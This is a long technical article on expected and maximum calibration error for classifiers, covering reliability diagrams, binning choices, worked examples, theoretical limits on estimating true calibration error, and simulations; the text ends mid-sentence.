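# Expected and maximum calibration error: what binned calibration metrics show and hide

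## What the two errors measure, with an example worked by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) measure how far a classifier's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that about eighty of a hundred answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. ECE is the average of the gaps between stated probability and observed accuracy, and MCE is the largest of them.

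A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. A model with K classes produces K probabilities that add up to one and predicts the class with the highest, so its confidence is never below 1/K. In binary tasks, where one class counts as "positive" (spam, disease, rain), writers usually define confidence as the probability of the positive class instead, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under this convention, a spam filter that assigns "spam" a probability of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.1, even though it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the email being harmless.

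Calibration matters mostly because people act on the predicted probabilities. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. As Silva Filho, Song and colleagues explain in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (2021), the best policy is then to raise the alarm only when the probability of the positive class exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This rule needs no further tuning if the model is calibrated. But if only 60% of the cases the model scores at 0.8 are positive, the rule produces far more false alarms than the user expects.

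### Rain forecasts and the reliability diagram

The idea predates machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a single number to every weather prediction, according to Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's review *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). In 1920 Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce. The table groups the forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points and gives the actual frequency of rain for each range. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53 percent) when the forecast was between 40 and 49 percent, and on 7 of the 31 occasions (23 percent) when it was between 20 and 29 percent. Checking such forecasts takes many of them, because a single dry day does not refute an 80 percent chance of rain, while a long run gives a frequency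 to compare with the stated probability.

A reliability diagram plots a table like Hallenbeck's. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe collecting many probability judgments on questions with known answers, sorting them into ranges (such as 0.60 to 0.69), computing the proportion correct in each range, and plotting that proportion against the range's mean judgment. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If only 70 percent of the statements given a probability of 0.8 are true, the point falls below the diagonal and the forecaster is overconfident; if 95 percent are true, the point lies above it and the forecaster is underconfident.

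Meteorologists called calibration "reliability", as in the title of Murphy and Winkler (1977), *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*. Murphy and Winkler looked at operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Machine-learning papers often credit the reliability diagram to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, although Silva Filho and colleagues list a line plot of this kind from 1963.

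*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) defines calibration for a forecaster who chooses each day's probability of rain from a fixed, finite list. For each value x on the list, one function records how often the forecaster announces x, and another records how often it rains on those days. The forecaster is well calibrated if the frequency of rain equals x for every x the forecaster uses, so that an audience can take the forecasts at face value.

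A model can have a low ECE and MCE and still be useless, because neither measures whether it can tell one case from another. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is also 0.7, so its ECE is zero.

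### The definitions, without bins and with them

Take all the predictions that a model would make at confidence p, over unlimited data, and let acc(p) be the share that are correct. As a function of p, this is the model's calibration curve. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the two errors in terms of it:

true ECE = the expected value of |acc(p) − p|

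true MCE = the maximum over p of |acc(p) − p|

The expected value weights the error at each confidence by how often the model gives that confidence, while the maximum ignores frequency. Strictly, the maximum should cover only confidences that the model gives, because accuracy at any other confidence is undefined. DeGroot and Fienberg include this restriction in their definition of calibration. Both quantities are true calibration errors, which are properties of the model and the population it is applied to and involve no sampling or bins.

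No finite test set yields either of them directly. DeGroot and Fienberg's forecaster had a short list of permitted numbers, and each would come up many times. A neural network's confidence can take practically any value, so hardly any two predictions share one, and the accuracy of a single prediction is either 0 or 1. The usual way out is Hallenbeck's. Cut the confidence scale into bins and treat all the predictions in one bin as a group. For bin i, three numbers matter:

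- wᵢ, the bin's share of all predictions
- confᵢ, the mean confidence of the predictions in the bin
- accᵢ, the proportion of them that are correct (in a binary task, the proportion that are positive)

The bin gap is gᵢ = accᵢ − confᵢ. A negative gap means that the model is overconfident there or, in a binary task, that it rates the positive class as too likely. The binned errors are then

ECE = Σ wᵢ |gᵢ|

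MCE = max |gᵢ|, over all bins that are not empty.

Both formulas, under these names, come from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They needed a way to measure whether recalibration, the adjustment of a trained model's confidences on held-out data, had worked. They used ten bins and the probability of the positive class. The same three researchers kept the formulas and the ten bins in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later authors usually cite.

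ECE had a forerunner in psychology. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, Adams and Adams used a "mean absolute discrepancy score" in 1961, which averaged the absolute differences between stated probability and proportion correct. Lichtenstein and colleagues criticized all the summary scores then available because none had won general acceptance, none separated overconfidence from underconfidence, and nothing was known about how the scores behave in samples. ECE and MCE don't separate overconfidence from underconfidence either, because taking the absolute value removes the sign of each gap.

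In an example from Pavlovic, a model labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad, and the confidence bins are 0.2 wide. The top bin contains three predictions, with confidences of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, and two of them are right. Accuracy is 0.667 and mean confidence is 0.867, so the gap (accuracy minus confidence) is −0.20. This bin has a weight of 3/9, so it adds 0.067 to the ECE. The four predictions between 0.6 and 0.8 have a gap of +0.0625 and add 0.028, and the two between 0.4 and 0.6 have a gap of −0.045 and add 0.01. The ECE comes to 0.104. The MCE is the largest gap in absolute value, which is the top bin's 0.20.

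The formula compares accuracy with the mean confidence in the bin. Some older diagrams put the marker at the bin's midpoint instead, which can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues give the extreme case of two bins and two predictions, a 0 for a negative case and a 1 for a positive one. Both predictions are exactly right, but markers at the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, would each be 0.25 away from the diagonal.

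Bins are commonly either equal-width or equal-mass. Equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the confidence scale, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a medical imaging paper, reports ECE and MCE with 15 equal-mass bins because equal-width bins leave the high-confidence range empty when one class is much rarer than the other. Equal-mass bins all have the same weight in ECE, and MCE cannot come from a bin with only a few cases unless the whole test set is tiny. However, a wide bin may group predictions with very different confidences.

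Guo and colleagues applied the two errors to neural networks with many classes. They kept equal-width bins, but grouped predictions by the confidence of the top-ranked class and scored that class as correct or incorrect. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the number of bins in that work as 15. The method is also used well outside machine learning. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* follows Guo and colleagues, including the 15 bins, in judging models that trace engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it.

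Switching from positive-class to top-label confidence changes the result, even when the predictions are identical. Silva Filho and colleagues work through 30 predictions over three classes with five equal-width bins. When they treat class 1 as positive and the other two as negative, the ECE is 0.187 and the MCE is 0.48. When they use top-label confidence, the ECE rises to 0.212 and the MCE falls to 0.30. Most of the change in MCE comes from the bin between 0.6 and 0.8. With class 1 as positive, this bin holds seven predictions with a mean of 0.77, and two of the seven are positive. Using top-label confidence adds four predictions in which class 3 had the highest probability. Three of these are correct, which raises the bin's accuracy from 0.29 to 0.45. Both results are valid, but they describe different probabilities, so an ECE or MCE figure is hard to interpret unless its author states which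 probability was binned.

### One family of norms

ECE and MCE sit at the two ends of one family, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the ℓp calibration errors. Writing k for the exponent, to keep it apart from the confidence p, the binned version is

(Σ wᵢ |gᵢ|ᵏ)^(1/k), for any k of at least 1.

At k = 1 this is ECE. At k = 2 it is the root-mean-square calibration error, which Kumar and colleagues use as their standard measure. As k goes to infinity, it approaches MCE. The true errors form the same family, with an expected value over the model's confidences replacing the weighted sum.

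For fixed bins and fixed data, the three always come in the same order:

ECE ≤ root-mean-square error ≤ MCE

The mean of the squared gaps equals the square of the mean absolute gap plus the variance of the absolute gaps, all weighted by wᵢ. A variance cannot be negative, so the root-mean-square error is at least ECE, which is the left-hand inequality. The right-hand inequality holds because an average of squares cannot exceed the largest square. The three errors are equal when every occupied bin has a gap of the same size, and they differ more as the gaps become more uneven.

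The formula also shows that bin size matters less as k grows. A bin with weight w and gap g, taken alone, contributes w^(1/k) times |g|. For a bin with 2 percent of the predictions, the factor w^(1/k) is 0.02 at k = 1, about 0.14 at k = 2 and about 0.68 at k = 10. As k goes to infinity, the factor approaches 1, however small the bin.

### Two models, three bins

Two imaginary models, A and B, each make 1,000 predictions with the same confidences: 900 at 0.95, 80 at 0.85 and 20 at 0.55. The predictions fall into three of ten equal-width bins. The models differ only in how many predictions in each bin are right.

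| Confidence | Predictions | A: right | A: accuracy | A: gap | B: right | B: accuracy | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 846 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 810 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 64 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

For Model A:

ECE = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.009 + 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.021

Root-mean-square error = √(0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.16) = √0.00349 ≈ 0.059

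MCE = 0.40

For Model B every gap is 0.05, so all three errors are 0.05.

Model A's ECE is less than half of Model B's, but its MCE is eight times as large. The root-mean-square error is slightly lower for Model B, at 0.050 against 0.059, so raising the exponent from 1 to 2 is enough to reverse the ECE ranking. Model A is more accurate, with 913 correct predictions against 884.

Every gap here is negative, so the ECE equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy and can be computed without bins. Mean confidence is 0.934 for both models, which gives an ECE of 0.021 for A and 0.050 for B. This shortcut fails when some gaps are positive and others negative, because they offset each other in the overall difference but not in the ECE.

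ECE and MCE also disagreed, though less sharply, in early work. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues recalibrated a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) on a simulated dataset using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to its raw scores. The ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.15, while the MCE fell from 0.35 to 0.32. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, whereas the example above makes the conflict as stark as possible.

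Which of the two models is better calibrated depends on who will use it. Suppose a laboratory accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.8 without review and sends the rest to a specialist, along with the model's answer and confidence. The specialist never sees the other 980 predictions, and needs to know how far accuracy departs from confidence among the doubtful cases, in which direction, and how many cases that figure is based on. Model B's answers at 0.55 confidence are right half the time, which is close to the stated confidence, while Model A's are wrong 17 times out of 20. If there are only two possible answers, the specialist would be right more often by choosing the opposite of Model A's answer in these cases.

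The specialist can't see this from A's ECE of 0.021, because the 900 routine predictions dominate the average. The MCE of 0.40 does match the gap in the specialist's cases, but only because those cases happen to fall in the worst bin. MCE doesn't identify which bin it comes from. A colleague who deals only with predictions at 0.95 would pick the wrong model by MCE, since the gap there is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. For both users, the table row covering their own predictions is more useful than either summary.

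The specialist should also check how many predictions each bin holds. In a bin of 20, one more or one fewer correct answer changes the gap by 0.05 but changes the ECE by at most 0.001. Model B's gap at 0.55 comes from a single prediction, since it got 10 right and 11 would have matched its confidence exactly. A perfectly calibrated model would miss by chance by about 0.09 on average in a bin of this size at this confidence, so B's gap there is no evidence of miscalibration. Its equal gap on the 900 predictions at 0.95 is far too large to be chance. Model A's 3 out of 20 is also hard to explain by chance, because a calibrated model would do that badly only about three times in ten thousand. The noise floor is the ECE or MCE expected from a perfectly calibrated model on a finite sample, and small bins raise it much more for MCE than for ECE.

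A standard reliability diagram would not settle any of this because, as Guo and colleagues warn, it does not show the proportion of samples in each bin. Model A's diagram has two points close to the diagonal and one far below it, while model B's has three points just under the line. Most people shown both would call B better calibrated, without knowing that A's stray point represents 20 predictions and one of its neighbours 900. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a paper on the effects of genetic variants, gives uneven counts as a reason to report ECE alongside the diagram. In meteorology, Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, trace the ambiguity of these plots mainly to uneven distributions of forecasts and the choice of bins, and say both problems had long been noted. Simple remedies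 include printing the count beside each point, scaling the marker to it, or drawing a histogram of the confidences underneath.

### What the names can mean

The E in ECE usually stands for "expected", after the expected value in the population definition. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer "estimated calibration error" for the binned figure because it is computed from a validation or test sample. The formula is the same, but their name more clearly distinguishes the computed number from the true error it estimates.

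"MCE" is more confusing, because a different name can also mean a different formula. Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error, which is a kind of average. It is the square root of the mean squared difference between the model's probability for each class and the true frequency, averaged over predictions and classes. Their motive is medical. If a system gives a patient a 50 percent chance of a benign tumour and a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer, the 10 percent ought to be right too, and top-label confidence leaves it out. The measure is sensible, but it contains no maximum over bins, so it is not comparable with MCE in the sense used here.

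The course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, from the University of Washington, defines another variant of MCE, which multiplies each gap by the probability of that prediction value before taking the largest. It presents the weighting as a design choice and mentions the unweighted maximum as the alternative. In the example above, the weighting reverses the ranking that the unweighted maximum gives. Model A scores 0.009, which comes from its 900 good predictions, because the bin with the 0.40 gap contributes only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. Model B scores 0.045, so Model A is better by this measure, as it is by ECE. The weighted maximum is never larger than ECE and the unweighted maximum is never smaller, so if a paper reports an MCE below the ECE for the same bins, it isn't using the unweighted maximum.

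## What can be proved about binning

Changing the bins can change ECE and MCE even when the model and test data stay the same. Some of these changes follow rules that hold for every model, and the proofs are short.

They are easiest to follow with each bin written as a sum. For prediction j, let pⱼ be the confidence, and let yⱼ be 1 if the prediction is correct (in a binary task, if the case is positive) and 0 if not. The residual is rⱼ = yⱼ − pⱼ, so a prediction at 0.8 has a residual of 0.2 when it is right and −0.8 when it is wrong. A bin's gap is the mean of its residuals, and its weight times its gap is the sum of its residuals divided by n, the number of predictions. With Sᵢ for the sum in bin i,

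ECE = (1/n) Σ |Sᵢ|.

Residuals of opposite sign offset each other inside a bin. They cannot do so across bins, because the absolute value comes before the addition.

### Splitting a bin never lowers either error

Suppose a bin with sum S splits into two bins with sums S′ and S″. Then S = S′ + S″, and the triangle inequality gives |S| ≤ |S′| + |S″|. The other bins have not changed, so ECE stays the same or rises. The old bin's gap is a weighted average of the two new gaps, so at least one new gap is at least as large in absolute value, and MCE cannot fall either. Repeating the argument extends both results to any number of splits.

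The rule applies only if the new bins keep every old boundary. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 keeps them all, since it cuts each bin in half. Going from 10 to 15 removes the boundaries at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so predictions that used to be in separate bins can end up together.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.69, of which 79 are right, and 100 at 0.71, of which 61 are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are +0.10 and −0.10. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.7, which separates the two groups, so ECE and MCE are both 0.10. With 15 bins, one bin runs from 0.667 to 0.733 and contains all 200 predictions. Their mean confidence is 0.70 and 140 of them are right, so both errors are zero. With 20 bins, there is again a boundary at 0.7, and both errors are 0.10. A sequence such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 is therefore better for testing how ECE responds to finer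 bins, because each step divides every existing bin in two.

Expected and maximum calibration error can rise for two reasons when bins are split into finer ones. Finer bins can expose errors that coarser bins averaged away. They also hold fewer predictions, and random variation in small samples pushes both metrics upward.

### One bin, and one bin per prediction

Every binning splits the single bin that covers the whole scale, so that single bin gives the lowest possible value of both expected and maximum calibration error. This value is the absolute difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence.

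At the other extreme, each prediction has its own bin. ECE is then the mean of |yⱼ − pⱼ| and MCE is the maximum. Neither is very informative about calibration. A perfectly calibrated prediction at confidence p has an absolute error of 1 − p with probability p and an absolute error of p with probability 1 − p, so its expected absolute error is 2p(1 − p), or 0.18 at a confidence of 0.9. Model A, from the worked example with 1,000 predictions, would have an ECE of about 0.13 if its confidences differed just enough to put each prediction in its own bin. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would average about 0.12. Both models would almost certainly have an MCE of 0.95, because a single wrong answer at a confidence of 0.95 is enough to produce it.

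### When every gap has the same sign

If no gap is positive, then |Sᵢ| = −Sᵢ in every bin, and

ECE = −(1/n) Σ Sᵢ = mean confidence − accuracy.

This is the shortcut that worked for Models A and B, and it doesn't use bins. If no gap is negative, the same result holds with the sign reversed. So any binning whose gaps all have the same sign gives the same ECE as a single bin. If a model's calibration curve never crosses the diagonal, every binning has same-sign gaps given unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance can give a few small bins gaps of the opposite sign.

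MCE has no such protection. Model A is overconfident at all three of its confidences, and Model B is too, by 0.05 each time. Three binnings of the same predictions give these results:

| Bins | A: ECE | A: MCE | B: ECE | B: MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Ten equal-mass | 0.021 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Two equal-width | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

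Ten equal-mass bins hold 100 predictions each. The lowest bin contains Model A's 20 predictions at 0.55 and its 80 at 0.85, so its gap is (20 × −0.40 + 80 × −0.05)/100 = −0.12. The other nine bins hold the 900 predictions at 0.95. If the wrong answers are spread evenly among them, each has a gap of −0.01, and the ECE is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.021. With two equal-width bins, the upper bin holds every prediction because all the confidences are above 0.5.

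Model A has the lower ECE in all three rows. Model B has the lower MCE in the first two rows and Model A has the lower MCE in the third, although the predictions are the same throughout.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

ECE can depend on the choice of bins once a model is overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. Suppose every label in a binary task is a fair coin flip, and a model gives half the cases a confidence of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. The actual positive rate is 1/2 at both confidences, so the gaps are +1/4 and −1/4, and the true ECE and true MCE are both 1/4. With a single bin, the mean confidence and the positive rate are both 1/2, so both measured errors are zero. With two equal-width bins, both are 1/4.

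Kumar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.3 that, with unlimited data, a model's binned error is never larger than its true error, whatever the bins. This holds because a bin's gap is the average of acc(p) − p over the confidences in the bin, and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The proposition covers the root-mean-square error and every other finite exponent. The result also extends to MCE, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. They also point out that splitting bins brings the binned error closer to the true error from below.

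The proposition compares two population quantities. An ECE computed on a test set also includes gaps due to chance, so it can be higher or lower than the true error.

The proposition also does not limit how far the binned error can fall below the true error. Kumar and colleagues' Example 3.2 shows that for any set of bins, and any model whose output is a continuous one-to-one function from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, some population gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. All confidences in this population lie between 0.49 and 0.51. With ten equal-width bins, they occupy two bins that meet at 0.5. The mean confidence in the lower bin is 0.495, so the construction makes every case in the first 49.5 percent of the range from 0.49 to 0.5 positive and every other case in that range negative. The bin's positive rate is then also 0.495, so its gap is zero. The upper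 bin works the same way. But the true rate at any single confidence is either 0 or 1, which differs from that confidence by at least 0.49.

This example shows that a low binned ECE does not guarantee a low true ECE. Nobody expects a real classifier to behave like this. The population is constructed after the bins are fixed, so that they miss its miscalibration. A cut at 0.495 would reveal the miscalibration here, but another population could be constructed that the new bins would miss.

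### Why more data does not settle the true error

The calibration curve, which gives a model's accuracy at each confidence, is hard to estimate because a model with continuous output rarely repeats a confidence. Any estimate at one confidence has to use predictions at nearby confidences, which is reasonable only if accuracy changes slowly between them. Kumar and colleagues say that estimating the curve is impossible without such a smoothness assumption, and that the assumption cannot be verified in practice.

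*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a precise limit on upper bounds for the true ECE. Suppose a procedure computes such a bound from a test set, and the bound is valid with 95 percent probability for every possible population. If the model's output is continuous, then with 95 percent probability the bound will be at least the expected value of |y − p|, however large the test set. This is the value ECE takes when each prediction has its own bin, which is the useless upper extreme.

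A numerical example shows how their proof works. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives confidences that are all different and all close to 0.9. We draw a trillion cases from its population and treat the list as a second population. Each confidence occurs once in the list, so the accuracy at that confidence is 0 or 1, and the true ECE over the list is about 0.18. We then draw 10,000 test cases at random, with replacement, from the list. They look just like 10,000 cases from the original population unless the same case is drawn twice, which has a chance of at most about 1 in 20,000. A procedure that is valid for the list must nearly always report about 0.18 or more, so it will also nearly always do so for the original population, where the true ECE is zero.

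Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt the result from upper bounds to estimates, using the expected squared gap. If the model can output every value in some interval around a confidence c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are populations on which the estimator's average is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it (0.125 at c = 0.5). They also prove that one of their estimators that compares predictions with neighbouring confidences converges to the true value for any one model and population as the data grow, although no single sample size is large enough for all populations.

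With an assumption about smoothness, guarantees become possible. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, bound the error of binned ECE when the gap between accuracy and confidence never changes by more than L times the change in confidence. Their paper deals with unreliable labels. If the labels are free of error, the bound for M equal-width bins at 95 percent probability becomes

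|binned ECE − true ECE| ≤ L/M + √(2(M ln 2 + ln 40)/n).

Adding bins reduces the first term, which is the error from averaging within bins, but increases the second, which is sampling noise. For n = 10,000 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.15 with 10 bins, 0.10 with 30 and 0.13 with 100. The best number of bins grows roughly as the cube root of n. These are worst-case figures and typical errors are smaller, but a guarantee of 0.10 is little use for comparing models whose ECEs differ by 0.01.

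Guarantees are much easier to prove when binned ECE is the target rather than a proxy for the true ECE. For bins fixed in advance, and with no assumptions about the model, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the population's binned ECE exceeds the measured one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 predictions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.024. A user can therefore certify that binned ECE is low but, because of Example 3.2, cannot conclude anything from this about the true ECE.

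### The true maximum is harder still

If a model's confidence falls in some part of the scale with probability q, miscalibration there can change the true ECE by at most q, but it can change the true MCE by almost 1, however small q is.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated except at confidences between 0.70 and 0.71, where it is always wrong, and one prediction in a million falls in that range. Its true ECE is below 0.000001 and its true MCE is 0.71. A test set of 10,000 predictions has a 99 percent chance of containing none from that range, in which case nothing in the test set distinguishes the model from one with a true MCE of zero.

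MCE remains hard to estimate even if the model can output only a few distinct confidences. ECE is easier because the common values dominate it and soon gather enough data, whereas MCE still depends on the rarest value. Smoothness helps only partly, because it limits how quickly the gap can grow away from well-populated confidences but constrains it little at distant confidences that the model seldom outputs. A guarantee for MCE needs a minimum amount of data in every bin, which equal-mass bins provide.

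### A bound on all the gaps at once

Suppose n predictions are split into B equal-mass bins of m = n/B each. Once the confidences are known, each residual is either −pⱼ or 1 − pⱼ, so it lies in a range of width 1. If the residuals in a bin are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that their mean differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2mt²).

That takes care of one bin. The probability that at least one of B bins goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most 2B exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives

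t = √(ln(2B/α) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − α, every observed gap is within t of the average of acc(p) − p over the predictions in its bin. That average is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, so the model's MCE is below t.

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, ten equal-mass bins hold 1,000 predictions each, and t = √(ln 400/2,000), or about 0.055. Fifty bins hold 200 each, and t is about 0.14. An MCE of 0.10 is therefore proof of miscalibration at the 95 percent level with ten bins, but with fifty this bound does not rule out chance. Keeping t at 0.055 with fifty bins would take about 63,000 predictions.

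The same formula applies to equal-width bins if m is replaced by each bin's own count. For Model A, the choice of bins determines whether the largest gap exceeds the bound. With ten equal-mass bins of 100, the bound is 0.17 and the largest gap is only 0.12, because the 20 bad predictions at 0.55 share a bin with 80 that are nearly right. With ten equal-width bins, those 20 predictions have their own bin, and their gap of 0.40 exceeds the bound even though the smaller count loosens it to 0.39. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for every label to be as variable as a coin flip. Labels at a confidence of 0.95 vary much less, so sharper inequalities give tighter bounds there.

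Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove almost the same formula for histogram binning, with m − 1 in place of m. This recalibration method sorts held-out predictions into equal-mass bins and replaces each confidence with the observed positive rate in its bin. Unlike measuring gaps at known confidences, it has to work on new cases, and it uses the same data to set the bin boundaries and estimate the rates. Earlier proofs avoided this reuse of data by using half the data for the boundaries and half for the rates. Gupta and Ramdas show that the split is unnecessary because, given the boundaries, the cases inside a bin behave like independent draws from that bin, provided that the few cases that mark the boundaries are left out.

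For ten bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 10 percent risk of failure, the earlier analysis required about 17,500 predictions to guarantee the result for a randomly chosen case. Gupta and Ramdas's analysis requires only 1,500 for that guarantee and 2,900 for one that covers all bins together. On a credit-default dataset, 500 were enough in practice for the guarantee on a randomly chosen case. Gupta and Ramdas suggest about 5 bins for 1,000 predictions, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

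*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) gives a calibration guarantee for any fixed, finite set of bins. The strength of the guarantee depends on the bin with the fewest cases, so poorly chosen boundaries can make it nearly worthless. When equal-mass binning divides n cases into B bins, the number of cases in the smallest bin grows in proportion to n/B with high probability.

### Tiny changes in confidence

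The true ECE can also change sharply when a model's confidences barely change, and more data would not fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, a and b. Input a is always negative and b is always positive. A model that assigns 1/2 to both is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. Suppose the confidence for a falls to 1/2 − ε and the confidence for b rises to 1/2 + ε, for an arbitrarily small positive ε. The two inputs now have different confidences, with true rates of 0 and 1, so the true ECE and the true MCE both jump to 1/2 − ε.

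The second model is better by any ordinary standard, since it ranks every positive case above every negative one. Its ECE is higher because its confidences now separate positive cases from negative ones, but their values don't match how often the cases are actually positive.

Binning does not reliably remove the jump. Błasiok and colleagues note that with equal-width bins, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An even number puts a boundary at 1/2 and separates the two inputs, while an odd number puts 1/2 in the middle of a bin that holds both. The second model's ECE is almost 0.5 with the ten bins that Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used, and zero with the 15 that Guo and colleagues used.

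Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, regard this as a sign of a deeper problem. A large ECE can mean that the model is badly miscalibrated, or that an imperceptible change to its outputs would make it perfectly calibrated. Low-precision arithmetic routinely makes such changes when it discards the last digits of a number. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the average distance from a model's confidences to those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the example, this distance is at most ε. They prove that the true ECE is never smaller than this distance, so a model with a low true ECE is close to calibrated, but a model with a high one may be close too. Smooth replacements for ECE start from the idea of measuring this distance.

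How much ECE's discontinuity matters in practice is disputed. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly where the jumps occur. If there are finitely many possible inputs, ECE can jump only at a model that assigns exactly the same confidence to two or more of them, and a model chosen at random has probability zero of doing so. This reassurance does not extend to a continuous range of inputs. For that case, they construct a perfectly calibrated model that gives no single confidence with positive probability, then alter it slightly so that the last digits of each confidence encode the label. ECE jumps from zero to a value that does not shrink as the alteration gets smaller.

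Chidambaram and colleagues also compared binned ECE with a version that removes the jumps by adding random noise to the model's raw scores. They found the two nearly identical on standard image-classification models and concluded that the theoretical problems may not arise in practice. This is good evidence that reported ECEs are not fragile in the way the two-input example suggests, but weaker evidence that they are close to the true ECE. Adding noise averages over neighbouring confidences, as binning does, so errors that alternate on a finer scale would cancel out in both.

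### What zero error still allows

Even if none of these difficulties applied and a model's true ECE and true MCE were known to be exactly zero, the model could still ignore its input, like the forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. Any model that always outputs the base rate, the overall share of positive cases, scores zero on both metrics under every binning. Gopalan and Hu observe that the ideal model, which outputs the true probability for each input, also scores zero, so calibration error cannot distinguish the best possible model from one that always outputs the base rate.

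Calibration does guarantee that a threshold based on the losses from the two possible mistakes, like the 0.8 for raising an alarm, makes the best use of the forecast. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1. But if it rains on 30 percent of days and the forecast is always 0.3, following the threshold means carrying the umbrella every day, with an average loss of 0.07. A forecaster who knew in advance which days would be wet could reduce that to zero.

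Zero calibration error can also hide opposite errors in different groups of people. Suppose a model gives every patient in two equally large groups a 0.7 risk of a disease, but 90 percent of the first group have it and 50 percent of the second. The overall rate is 70 percent, so ECE and MCE are both zero, even though the model underestimates the first group's risk by 0.2 and overestimates the second's by 0.2. Finer bins cannot reveal these errors, because all the patients have the same predicted risk. Gopalan and Hu describe the more common case of a small group with an unusual medical history, for whom a model can be badly off without much effect on the total.

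Multicalibration, a stricter requirement introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. The choice of groups depends on the data and computing power available. A more modest check is to compute ECE separately for groups that do not overlap, using the same confidence bins. The average of these ECEs, weighted by group size, is never below the overall ECE. This follows from the triangle inequality, because sorting predictions by group as well as by confidence splits the bins further. For the two groups of patients, the average is 0.2 and the overall ECE is zero.

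## Simulations in which the true error is known

Simulations can show how far a measured ECE usually is from the true one, whereas the proofs only limit how far it can be. Real test sets can't show this because nobody knows a real model's calibration curve, which is needed to calculate the true ECE. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the curve and the spread of confidences, calculates the true error from them, then draws test sets from the simulated model and measures the error on each one. The average measured error minus the true error is the bias of the measure.

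### The noise floor of a perfectly calibrated model

The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes n predictions, all with confidences close to p, and equal-mass binning sorts them into B bins of m = n/B. Each residual (outcome minus confidence) has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1 − p). A bin's gap is the average of m residuals, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is

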